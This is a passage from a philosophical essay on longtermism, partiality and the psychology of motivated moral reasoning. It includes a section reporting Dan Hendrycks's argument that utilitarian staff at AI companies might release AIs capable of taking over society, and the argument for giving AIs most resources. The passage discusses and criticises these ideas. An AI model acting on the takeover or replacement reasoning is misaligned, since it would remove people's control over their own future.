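Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, and Parfit did not. He compared two medical programmes that would each prevent a thousand disabled births a year. One would treat pregnant women, so that the same children were born healthy. The other would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they had different, healthy children. Only the first programme benefits particular children who would otherwise have been disabled, yet Parfit thought the two equally worthwhile. He proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. By this principle the dirty plant is the worse choice, but the principle does not apply to extinction, which changes how many people live.

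Other philosophers hold that an act can wrong someone without leaving her worse off overall. Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto an island, and one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man would rather have the gold and the broken arm than neither, but he still seems to have a grievance. Similarly, Ines might have a right to a home that other people haven't flooded. The comparison isn't exact, because the rich man could have given the islander gold without hurting him, whereas nobody could have given Ines a life on dry land. Still, a person-affecting view needs some such addition to protect future people at all, and either of these would let a critic oppose the dirty plant and stay neutral about filling the galaxy.

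### Creating miserable lives

A more serious objection concerns lives that are bad. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive this year will live for two years in constant pain and then die. On a strict person-affecting view, conceiving her can't be worse for her, because otherwise she would not exist, and someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare with hers. But having that child is wrong if anything is. The strict view also gives no reason against creating a billion people who will suffer all their lives.

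Most defenders therefore accept the Asymmetry: there is a strong reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. The usual explanation is that a miserable child will exist and have a complaint, but if nobody conceives a happy child, there is no one to complain. This fits well with Scanlon's idea that morality is about what we can justify to each person. But it assumes that the miserable child's life is bad for her even though she would not have been better off never existing. If a life can be bad for someone in that way, a happy life can presumably be good for someone, and defenders have to explain why that gives us no reason to create it.

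If only complaints count, it would be better if everybody alive now agreed to have no children and humanity died out. Any long human future will include some people whose lives are not worth living, and their misery would count against creating that future while everyone else's happiness would count for nothing. Few of the people who object to longtermism on behalf of today's poor would welcome that result.

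The English philosopher John Broome found a problem with neutrality itself, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple could have a daughter, Ann, whose life would score either 60 or 80, depending on where they settled. If neutrality means that a world with Ann is exactly as good as a world without her, whichever score she has, then the two worlds with Ann are equally good. But Ann is better off at 80 and nobody else is affected, so that world must be better. Defenders can reply that worlds with and without Ann can't be ranked precisely, which is different from being equally good. That avoids the contradiction but makes many other comparisons impossible too.

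One compromise is to say that we have some reason to create a good life, but less than we have to save somebody who exists. If the risk of extinction per century, r, is 1 per cent, the donor's $1 million gift to extinction research is worth 10 lives in this century and 990 later ones, against 200 lives through bednets. She should then choose the research if creating a life counts for more than about a fifth as much as saving one. If r is 0.01 per cent, she should choose it if creating a life counts for more than about one five-hundredth as much. The compromise is more believable than either extreme, but her choice still depends on the same guess about r.

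### Vance, the Pope and the order of love

Conservatives who invoke closeness are usually thinking about foreigners, not about people who don't exist yet. In a Fox News interview in January 2025, Vice President JD Vance said it was a Christian idea to love your family first, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and only then to attend to the rest of the world. He accused the far left of reversing this order. The new administration had just suspended refugee admissions and frozen most foreign aid. When Rory Stewart, a former British minister, objected, Vance told him to search for "ordo amoris", a Latin phrase for the order of love, and asked whether anybody really thinks they owe a stranger thousands of miles away what they owe their own children.

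The phrase goes back to St Augustine, who described virtue as love in its proper order. In *On Christian Teaching*, he wrote that we should love all people equally but, since nobody can help everyone, should help those whom circumstances have brought close to us, as though they had been chosen by lot. On this account, closeness is a way of dividing up the work of helping, and distant people matter no less. If a donor can now save a child in Mali as easily as one in her own street, part of Augustine's reason for favouring the nearer child disappears.

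Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, gives Vance more support. He thought we should love the people closest to us more and, other things being equal, help them first. But he added that a man should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if his father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another needier, he thought no general rule could settle whom to help, so the decision took good judgement.

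Pope Francis answered Vance indirectly that February, in a letter to the American bishops that criticised the programme of mass deportations. He wrote that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. The true *ordo amoris*, he said, appears in the parable of the Good Samaritan, as a love that builds a fraternity open to everyone. The Samaritan rescues a man because he comes across him on the road, even though their peoples are hostile to each other. Cardinal Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV three months later, shared an article that said Vance was wrong.

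R. R. Reno, the editor of the conservative religious journal *First Things*, defended Vance by arguing that Christian tradition ranks the people we should love, starting with those nearest. This is a correct reading of Aquinas, and Francis's sentence about concentric circles is hard to reconcile with it if he meant that closeness never matters. But Francis was writing about deportation, where Aquinas's qualification about extreme need is the relevant part. The easy answer to Vance's question about his own children doesn't help us decide whether a government that already feeds and educates its citizens may turn away a family fleeing for their lives.

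Reno also has to account for Augustine's warning about love that goes no further than oneself. DeCosse notes that Augustine saw a single law in history, the choice between domineering self-love and the self-sacrificial love of God. A person who puts his own nation first could be acting from either love. Under the order of love, he should help some people before others, but he does wrong if he helps only them.

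### The philosophers' case for partiality

Secular philosophers have defended favouritism too. Bernard Williams, an English philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife. A utilitarian might look for a rule that permits him to save her, perhaps because the world goes better when husbands do this. Williams said that a man who needed such a rule would have "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife. Williams thought such attachments give people reasons to go on living, so a morality that required people to set them aside whenever doing so would produce more good overall would be too demanding.

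The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler tried in 1982 to define how much favouritism is reasonable. He proposed that each person may multiply the weight of his own interests by some number M. If M is 100, a man may keep his holiday unless giving it up would help others more than a hundred times as much as it would hurt him, though he is free to give it up anyway. Shelly Kagan soon objected that if the extra weight lets a man keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, it seems also to let him kill a stranger to get $10,000. Scheffler's permission therefore needs a separate rule against harming people, which depends on the distinction between harming and failing to help. A government that relies on partiality to justify cutting aid has to show that it is only declining to help.

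Peter Singer's drowning child example is a reply to all of this, because the passer-by who ought to rescue her is a stranger. Singer thinks the duty is the same whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away. He accepts that parents should give their own children special care, because children do badly without it and no institution provides it as well. But he rejects spending money on luxuries for one's own family while other people's children die for lack of something cheap.

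Williams and Singer disagree less about strangers than the political quarrel suggests. Suppose that a father counts his daughter's interests a thousand times as heavily as a stranger's. He has $5,000, which could either save a child from malaria by buying bednets or pay for a trip that does his daughter as much good as one extra week of life. The child may gain sixty years, or about 3,100 weeks. Even with his weighting, the trip is worth only 1,000 weeks, so he should buy the nets. If his daughter needed the $5,000 for an operation to save her life, he should pay for the operation. Putting his daughter first overwhelmingly favours her when she and a stranger have equal needs, but it makes little difference when her pleasures compete with a stranger's survival.

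States are different from fathers, because officials spend other people's money on behalf of the people who elected them. A health minister should look after her own country's patients for much the same reason that a lifeguard should watch his own stretch of beach. The political philosopher Robert Goodin used this sort of comparison in 1988 to argue that duties to compatriots are general duties to human beings, which we divide among states for convenience. A lifeguard isn't required to patrol the next beach, but if he sees somebody drowning there and no lifeguard on duty, the division of labour has broken down and he should go in. Refugees' own states have failed to protect them, so on Goodin's account they are the last people a "citizens first" rule should exclude.

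Priority for people close to us gives a donor little reason to prefer a child with malaria to people in the year 3000, since all of them are strangers to her. Taken strictly, it would favor giving to the local food bank over buying bednets. Critics who defend the distant poor against longtermism need some other reason, such as the urgency of the child's claim or the fact that the child already exists.

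### Hendrycks's "Suicidal Compassion"

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, turns the complaint that impartial people endanger their own side on a new target, utilitarians at AI companies. He accuses them of holding beliefs that could lead to human extinction. The title resembles Saad's phrase, but Hendrycks is criticizing impartial, calculated concern rather than an excess of feeling. An engineer could act on such concern without feeling anything for a machine, and it is close to what Bloom recommended as a replacement for empathy.

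The argument starts from total utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and suffering equally in any being that has them. If AI systems turn out to be sentient, their wellbeing counts too. They might get far more pleasure than humans from the same electricity, and they might vastly outnumber us. Utilitarianism would then favour giving them nearly everything. Philosophers have long used an imaginary creature like this, the "utility monster", as an objection to the theory. Hendrycks thinks somebody might build one. He cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss leaving 0.01 per cent of resources to humans and giving the other 99.99 per cent to AIs that benefit more. He also says that people at Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life that originated on Earth from risks to humans. The replacement of humanity by blissful AIs would be a disaster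 only of the second kind.

Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the utilitarians at these companies wants humans to die out, but he sees a danger when they face a trade-off. If the public voted to keep humans in charge of society and limit the power of AI, a utilitarian might think this would lock in a much worse future and be tempted to release AIs capable of taking over, accepting some risk of extinction. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarianism an "insider threat". He wants the government to block its influence once AI can do enough of the research for companies to depend less on individual employees.

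The logic holds for a strict total utilitarian who is confident that AIs can be happy. There is much less evidence that such people are in a position to act on it. Hendrycks relies on the guesses of one Berkeley researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and a further 5 per cent because they believe the fittest should survive. As evidence about the companies' leaders, Hendrycks mostly cites friendships, marriages and past links with effective altruism. The two people he quotes as friendly to handing over control, Matthew Adelstein and Tom Davidson, have worked at a think tank called Forethought, not at an AI developer. As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single human dictator.

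In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the member who shared the essay called it well informed and said effective altruists need an answer to it, though he did not agree with its conclusions. Others replied that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction. One noted that a utilitarian has reasons to keep humans in control, since AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anybody's wellbeing, so even somebody who wanted happy machines would have to solve the safety problem first. These replies show why a cautious utilitarian would side with humanity today, but they would no longer be convincing if people became confident that AIs were happy and well-meaning, which is the situation Hendrycks fears.

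The same thread includes an objection to his method. Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because it leads to a conclusion that most people hate, but impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they hated. Slavery is also at the centre of *'Suicidal Compassion'* (Sibarium, 2026), an article with nearly the same title that appeared sixteen days later in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. It profiles staff at the AI company Anthropic, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In a 2025 blog post, Carlsmith wrote that near-term AIs might well be conscious and that "the default plan is to treat them like property", but added that he was not saying AI is slavery. According to the article's headline, officials think that AI might be justified in going rogue. In those lines, Carlsmith defends the more modest claim that if AIs can suffer, people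 should not ignore it. People can worry about how to treat AIs and still want humans to stay in charge.

A person-affecting view lets us oppose replacing humanity with happier AIs without caring less about anyone who exists. Replacement would be terrible for the people who died and, on that view, better for nobody, since the AIs would lose nothing by never being built. The view gives less help once the AIs are running, because their interests would then count too. At that point, a better argument is that officials hold power in trust. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to power a machine that feels bliss. However much bliss the machine would feel, the mayor should refuse, because the parks belong to the people of Chicago.

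### Eigenism and the family dog

Hendrycks has a more ambitious remedy. He calls it Eigenism, and it makes concern for others depend on how closely they are connected to oneself. A person's identity, in this theory, is a pattern of memories, values and relationships, parts of which other people also carry. A wife remembers years of private history, and a child picks up her father's way of looking at things. To judge an outcome, an eigenist takes each individual's wellbeing, w, multiplies it by that individual's connectedness to the eigenist, c, and adds up the results:

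value = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Under the theory, the connectedness of everybody alive also adds up to 1, so there is a fixed amount of concern to share out. Individuals who carry the same information split the credit for it, so a thousand identical copies of an AI would together count for about as much as one. Trillions of barely happy machines could never outweigh a human society through numbers alone. Connectedness also fades as each generation passes on less of the pattern. On this theory, people owe a good deal to their grandchildren and very little to beings a million years from now, so strong longtermism fails as well.

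Hendrycks has published illustrative estimates for a typical person. Some of them are as follows.

| Who | How many | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Family dog | 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Strangers of the same culture | 300 million | 7.5 trillionths | 0.0022 |
| Foreign strangers | 7.8 billion | 0.63 trillionths | 0.0049 |

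A commenter in the forum thread complained that the family dog has about 75 per cent of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. The formula's figure is roughly 78 per cent. The dog also outweighs all 300 million strangers of one's own culture, and counts for as much as six billion foreigners. These numbers measure connectedness, which the formula multiplies by wellbeing, and a dog presumably has less to lose than a person. But even if a dog lost only a hundredth as much as a person by dying, the formula would favour saving the dog over sixty million foreigners. An only child has about twelve times the weight of all strangers on Earth combined.

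Hendrycks says that the estimates are rough, and that the hours of contact and rates of forgetting behind them are informed guesses. He points out that strangers' combined weight is about the same as that of a person's extended family, so it can be rational for someone to support a policy that leaves them slightly worse off and helps millions. He adds that people have other reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from a society that condemns cruelty. Still, these weights justify only a tiny amount of help, far less than Vance's order of love does. If every foreigner on Earth could have one extra good day, an eigenist with these weights should give up about twelve minutes of his own good time to bring it about.

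Hendrycks also says that Eigenism isn't tribalism, because shared traits such as race carry almost no weight. But on his figures, a stranger from one's own culture counts about twelve times as much as a foreigner, so small weights still determine the choice between two strangers.

The fullest reply so far is *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog of Matthew Adelstein, whom Hendrycks criticised. Adelstein's main complaint is that similarity isn't morally important. If two people differ only in that one shares his favourite colour, he argues, he has no reason to care more about her. He says that on Hendrycks's weights a person matters 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. The table above puts the figure at about 900 billion. Hendrycks's examples of misguided impartiality include Zell Kravinsky, an American philanthropist who gave a kidney to a stranger.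 Kravinsky calculated that the operation carried a 1 in 4,000 risk of death, and thought that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times somebody else's. Most people would not go as far as he did, but his weighting is much closer to ordinary morality than 900 billion to one.

Adelstein also attacks the rule about splitting credit. Under this rule, if Bob is being tortured, creating a million copies of him in the same agony would make the world almost no worse, because the copies would share the concern already given to Bob. And if everybody alive were miserable, adding a crowd of slightly less miserable people would count as an improvement, since the newcomers would take some of the weight. Eigenism can therefore recommend creating miserable people, whereas the person-affecting view only struggled to explain why doing so is wrong.

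Adelstein's best argument is that Eigenism misdescribes love. A man should help his wife for her sake, whereas an eigenist helps her because she shares part of his identity. Williams made the same complaint about utilitarians, and the thought that she holds 9 per cent of his identity is surely one thought too many. Eigenism also implies that a man should rescue a stranger's child over his own if the stranger's child resembles him more. Hendrycks wanted a formal theory of common-sense partiality, but parents don't love their children in proportion to resemblance, and adoptive parents wouldn't think they should.

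### Would caring about the far future make life less meaningful?

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Stefan Riedener accepts that the usual arguments for discounting the future either fail or are too weak to rule out strong longtermism. But he objects that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our own lives less authentic and less meaningful.

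Riedener assumes that a good life consists of several things that are valuable in themselves, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and that the forms they take depend on a person's culture. He also assumes that lives in the far future will differ from ours in ways we can't imagine. It follows that we don't know what will make those lives good, and might not be able to appreciate it if somebody told us. Concern for such lives would be rather hollow, like praising a poem in a language one can't read. Riedener also thinks that our lives gain meaning by promoting things that are valuable and that express who we are. He suggests that it would be absurd to say that members of an extinct human species had meaningful lives because people today enjoy classical music.

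Longtermists can reject either assumption. If wellbeing is just pleasure and the absence of pain, we know what to promote, whatever creatures exist in a million years. Even if it's more than that, people in the far future will probably not want to be lonely, hungry or in pain. Early humans would be baffled by a video call, but they would recognise the wish to talk to a friend. Projects such as asteroid defence need no more knowledge than that. Riedener's reasons also concern the giver's life, and it isn't clear how much the giver's sense of meaning should count against other people's lives. They apply even less to governments, because governments don't have lives to make meaningful.

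He therefore concludes that his argument undermines the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now.

Scheffler, who held that individuals may favour themselves, has since argued that meaning also depends on the future. In his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lifespan, but that everyone else will die thirty days after they do. Most people would find this horrifying, and many would lose interest in cancer research or in writing books, even though their own lives would be no shorter. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* summarises his idea of a "collective afterlife" as the claim that our projects and relationships draw much of their meaning from the belief that other people will live after us.

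If Scheffler is right, people have a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on adding up the happiness of possible people. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept this reason, because it concerns how extinction would affect the lives of people who exist. It's a reason to want successors who live decently and carry on some of what we value, which requires far fewer than 10²⁴ people. It also doesn't compete with the claims of the child who needs a bednet the way strong longtermism does, because the value of having successors doesn't grow in proportion to the expected population.

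## Do people use the greater good to defend what they already wanted?

People can use a sound argument as a pretext, and asking them rarely settles whether they are doing so, because people who rationalise usually believe their own explanations. Psychologists have tested for this indirectly. They give people a moral choice, change a detail that almost everyone considers irrelevant, and see whether the principles people endorse change with it.

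### Chip and Tyrone

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) first asked 238 Californian students which facts about a victim should matter when someone decides whether to harm one person for a greater good. Eighty-seven per cent said race should not matter, and the same share said nationality should not. Liberals and conservatives largely agreed.

Another 88 students then read a version of the footbridge case in which somebody pushes the large man to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half of them, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 people belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The rest read about Chip Ellsworth III and the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names hinted at race without mentioning it. Students judged the sacrifice and rated their agreement with general statements, including that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die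 to save a larger number, and that we should never break the rule against killing innocents, even when the net result would be better. Uhlmann and colleagues combined these seven-point ratings into an index of how far each person accepted the greater good as a justification.

Liberals scored 0.8 higher on the index when the victim was Chip than when he was Tyrone. The more conservative students scored almost the same either way. Discover reported that conservatives were more willing to sacrifice Tyrone, but Uhlmann and colleagues found no such difference. Their sample leaned left, so the students they treated as conservative were probably close to the centre.

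The two orchestras made that comparison harder to interpret, so the next study changed only the man's name. In its scenario, an overcrowded lifeboat is about to sink, and someone must decide whether to throw off a man so badly injured that he will die anyway. Among 176 students and members of the public, liberals again accepted the sacrifice more readily when the man was named Chip, but the gap was 0.38, less than half as wide as before. Uhlmann and colleagues asked the members of the public whether they would have answered differently if the man had been of another race, and 92 per cent said no.

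Uhlmann and colleagues tested whether liberals believe, on reflection, that a black man's life deserves extra protection because of past injustice. They gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. Students who held this view would have treated Chip and Tyrone differently and defended the difference. Instead, the students were almost perfectly consistent, 24 of them gave exactly the same ratings twice, and all of them wrote that race should play no part. But liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both. The students seem to have treated their principle as a general one, although the first victim's name had influenced which principle they picked.

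But the study was very small. Its published statistics are consistent with an analysis that counted each student's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence. That would make the liberals' initial bias look more certain than it was.

### Iraqi and American civilians

The trolley stories revealed this bias mostly in liberals, so Uhlmann and colleagues looked for a subject on which conservatives had strong feelings. Early in the Iraq war, they gave 144 students a story in which military leaders order an attack that they know may kill innocent civilians, though they don't intend it to. In one version, American troops attack Iraqi insurgents and Iraqi civilians die; in the other, Iraqi insurgents attack American troops and American civilians die. In both, the leaders reason that a few deaths now will prevent more later.

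Conservatives scored 0.7 higher on the index when the victims were Iraqi. Liberals leaned slightly the other way, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The story changes the attackers along with the victims, so conservatives may have been backing their own army rather than valuing Iraqi lives less. Either way, they would be rationalising if they then presented their verdict as a general rule about saving lives.

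In the last study, 92 students unscrambled sentences before reading the same war stories. One group's sentences included words such as "flag" and "loyal", and the other's included words such as "diversity" and "equal". Students given the patriotic words were more accepting of the Iraqi deaths, by 4.17 to 3.59 on the seven-point index. The words made no reliable difference when the victims were American. This design matters because the researchers supplied the motive themselves, but it relies on word-priming, the weakest method in the paper. Other psychologists have often failed to reproduce word-priming findings. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues could not reproduce the most famous one, in which words about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly.

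The evidence from these five studies is weaker than their agreement suggests. Psychologists usually count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. In four of the five studies, the figure for the key result was between 3 and 5 per cent. If an effect is real and the samples are big enough to detect it, most results should fall well below 5 per cent. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

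In related work with larger samples, Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,116 participants for *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, varying whether the person to be sacrificed was guilty or innocent. When he was guilty, people were less reluctant to harm him but no more concerned about the number saved. If that holds generally, greater-good verdicts may mostly reflect how much protection people think the victim deserves. Many people consider guilt relevant, though, so varying it isn't the same test as changing a name.

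Inconsistency also has more charitable explanations. Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015) prefer the term "moral flexibility" in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, a review that Pizarro co-wrote. On this account, people badly want to do the right thing, but different situations bring different principles to mind. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, trace political disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm. A liberal who assumes that black men are often mistreated might suspect that whoever threw Tyrone off the bridge picked him for his race. That suspicion would be a reason, perhaps a mistaken one, rather than a pretext. But the liberals in the Tyrone studies didn't offer it. They said that race was irrelevant, though their first answers suggest that it mattered.

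### Facts that follow the verdict

Someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion can keep the principle of doing the most good and adjust their estimates of what does good. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) tested whether people do this.

A survey asked 1,567 visitors to a psychology website about the death penalty, harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. For each practice, people rated how wrong it would be even if it worked, and then estimated how well it works. Few people thought harsh interrogation was both wrong and effective, although the two views are compatible. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* reports that the more firmly people thought condom lessons were wrong even if they prevented pregnancy, the less they believed that condoms prevent it. Similarly, people who thought it wrong to push a man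 off a footbridge to stop a trolley also thought it less likely that his body would stop it.

An obvious objection is that people condemn the death penalty because they think it doesn't deter anyone, not the other way round. To test this, Liu and Ditto tried to change only people's moral views. Participants gave their opinions of the death penalty before and after reading one of two essays. One essay argued that executing murderers is right in itself, the other that it is wrong in itself, and neither mentioned deterrence or wrongful convictions. Both essays shifted readers' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Readers whom the essay had turned against executions now thought that executions deterred less crime and killed more innocent people.

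Barron, Becker and Huck report a similar result in *Motivated Political Reasoning*, based on a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. The preregistration and the sample make it better evidence than the Chip and Tyrone studies. People's moral values influenced their factual beliefs in line with their existing politics, but paying them to hold convenient beliefs did not distort what they believed. Moral conviction may therefore bias an estimate more than financial self-interest does. If so, a donor with nothing to gain from her conclusion can still make this kind of error.

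Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, argues in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* that arguments from consequences are easy to bend toward a conclusion people already favour, because they depend on disputed facts and guesses about behaviour. He expects people who are good at this kind of reasoning to be better at bending it too. In his own research on climate change, the people who understood science best were the most divided along cultural lines. Liu and Ditto found this kind of bending in both parties, and more of it among conservatives, though they call the difference modest.

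Strong longtermism leaves more room for motivated reasoning than most moral arguments, because the choice between bednets and extinction research can depend on a guess about the level of risk in later centuries. These experiments show that an honest person could choose a guess to suit their preferred conclusion without noticing, and that the result would look like a calculation. They don't show that longtermists have done this.

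### Accepting sacrifice and caring about everyone

Someone who would push the man off the footbridge may care about saving the five, or may just not mind harming him. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 students fourteen dilemmas of this kind and personality questionnaires. Students who more often chose to sacrifice one person scored higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.38), which means low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking. One item was "I like to see fist-fights". They also scored higher on Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative outlook (0.35), and on a measure of finding life meaningless (0.21).

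A correlation of 0.38 means that psychopathy scores account for about a seventh of the variation in answers, so most of it has other causes. The participants were also ordinary undergraduates, and several studies of prisoners and psychiatric patients had found no reliable link. The result also doesn't count against utilitarianism itself, a point the philosopher Tyler Paytas makes in the title of his reply, *Sometimes psychopaths get it right* (Paytas, 2014).

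In the usual moral dilemmas, causing harm saves many people, so a callous person and a caring one can give the same answer. Later researchers separated the two by adding dilemmas where the harm achieves too little to be worth it, a method the psychologist Paul Conway describes in *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?* Someone who cares about results should accept the harm in the first kind and refuse it in the second. People with antisocial traits are less bothered by causing harm and also less responsive to results. In Conway's words, they "leap at the opportunity to cause harm for the flimsiest reason". This is the clearest laboratory example of people using the greater good as an excuse.

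In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) separated the two attitudes more directly. Utilitarianism departs from everyday morality in two ways. It permits what they call instrumental harm, which is harming innocent people when this produces more good overall. It also requires what they call impartial beneficence, which is caring equally about everyone's wellbeing, however distant they are, and making large sacrifices accordingly. People taking the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane and colleagues developed, rate their agreement from one to seven with four statements about instrumental harm and five about impartial beneficence.

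The table paraphrases one statement from each half of the scale, as listed in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, and gives the traits that go with agreement. The correlations in the last row come from *The costs of being consequentialist*, in which people judged dilemmas of each type. They show how strongly each half of the scale went with thinking the utilitarian choice less wrong.

| | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
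|---|---|---|
| Example | Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds | A person must give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life |
| Empathic concern | Lower | Higher |
| Identifying with all humanity | Lower | Higher |
| Concern for future generations | Lower | Higher |
| Correlation with judgements of matching dilemmas | 0.62 | 0.22 |

Support for instrumental harm was also associated with psychopathic traits, and support for impartial beneficence with being religious. In the general public, the two attitudes were independent, so whether someone would sacrifice the man on the bridge barely predicts whether they would give up their own money for strangers.

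These findings count against one version of the charge that concern for the future goes with callousness. Among ordinary people, those who care more about future generations feel more for others and are less willing to harm innocents. But most longtermist arguments come from people with philosophical training, and in a sample of moral philosophers, Kahane and colleagues found that the two attitudes were closely linked. The correlation of 0.22 is also rather weak, so agreeing that everyone matters equally is only a modest guide to what people say about helping several strangers instead of one relative. When the dilemma was about money, 83 per cent sided with the relative.

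The distinction between accepting instrumental harm and caring about everyone's good also applies to political speech. A minister who says that some people must suffer for the good of the country has expressed a view about instrumental harm, or at least about withholding help. He could hold that view without caring about everyone's good. He would show that he cares by sacrificing something of his own for people who can do nothing for him.

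### Reflection and past good deeds

Research by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggests that professional philosophers are also prone to these errors. In a 2012 study, they gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 study, they encouraged participants to take their time and consider how other versions of a case might strike them. This did not reduce the effect, even among philosophers who said they already had settled opinions on the subject.

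Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust also compared how ethics professors and other professors behave. Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, against 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat the previous evening, against 45 per cent of the others, a difference too small to be reliable. Ethicists were no better at voting, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, so a new argument changes what they say more than what they do.

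However, reflecting on an argument can change people's behaviour a little, even when the change is inconvenient. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer later assigned over a thousand students to classes on either eating meat or charitable giving, then examined what they bought on campus. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent after the class on meat, but did not change in the other group.

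Good deeds or noble beliefs may also make people feel entitled to behave worse elsewhere, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001 that students who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. By analogy, someone who donates to research on preventing human extinction might feel excused from helping a sick neighbour.

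The evidence for moral licensing is poor. A 2015 review of 91 studies by Irene Blanken and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small to moderate. In 2019, Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected those results for journals' preference for positive findings, and their estimates ranged from slightly below zero to 0.18. Several teams have repeated well-known licensing experiments and found no effect. Critics who say that concern for the far future licenses neglect of present people are relying on an effect that may not exist or may be too small to matter much.

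### Rights as rationalisation

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene thinks the people who rationalise are usually those who appeal to rights and duties. When he scanned people's brains as they considered dilemmas, cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas linked to emotion. He concluded that people feel alarm at the thought of pushing somebody, decide that it is wrong, and then look for a principle to justify that judgment. In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, he describes talk of rights as a way of presenting gut feelings as facts and ending the argument. He regards weighing good and bad consequences as slow and deliberate, and recommends it when groups with different feelings have to settle a dispute.

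The Chip and Tyrone studies partly support Greene. Their index included agreement that we should never violate the principle against killing innocents, whatever the result, and liberals supported that absolute rule more when the innocent man was Tyrone. Uhlmann and colleagues also give political examples. Many American conservatives opposed stem cell research, arguing that no number of cures could justify destroying embryos, and then defended civilian deaths in Iraq as justified by a greater good. Many liberals opposed the invasion of Iraq, arguing that America shouldn't interfere in other countries, but had approved of intervening in Bosnia.

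The experiments on reflection give Greene much less support. In 2012, he and two colleagues reported that people accepted more sacrifices after working through tricky puzzles that reward a second thought. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, a student project, describes a 2019 attempt that found no difference, with average ratings of 3.54 after the puzzles and 3.66 without them. PsyPost reports that Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that asking people to think about their reasons made them *more* sensitive to moral rules. Guy Kahane adds, in a commentary on Conway's essay, that if thinking hard merely helps people override a strong feeling, as it might help them walk away from the scene of a train wreck, this doesn't show whether they should override it.

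Research on punishment shows that people may justify it by its consequences while judging on other grounds. In 2002, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson asked people to sentence fictional offenders. Participants said they approved of deterrence as a reason to punish, but they sentenced for retribution. Their sentences depended heavily on how much punishment the offender seemed to deserve, and hardly at all on facts that matter for deterrence, such as how hard the crime was to detect.

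Both kinds of principle can therefore be pretexts. Rules have the practical advantage that other people can see whether someone has broken them. If a man says he will never let a patient die to save money, his neighbours will notice when he does. If he says he will let patients die only when this does more good in the long run, they have to check his calculations to know whether he has kept his word. But a rule can also be an excuse for doing nothing, since someone who says that charity begins at home can follow that rule all his life without giving any money away.

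### Warnings from utilitarian writers

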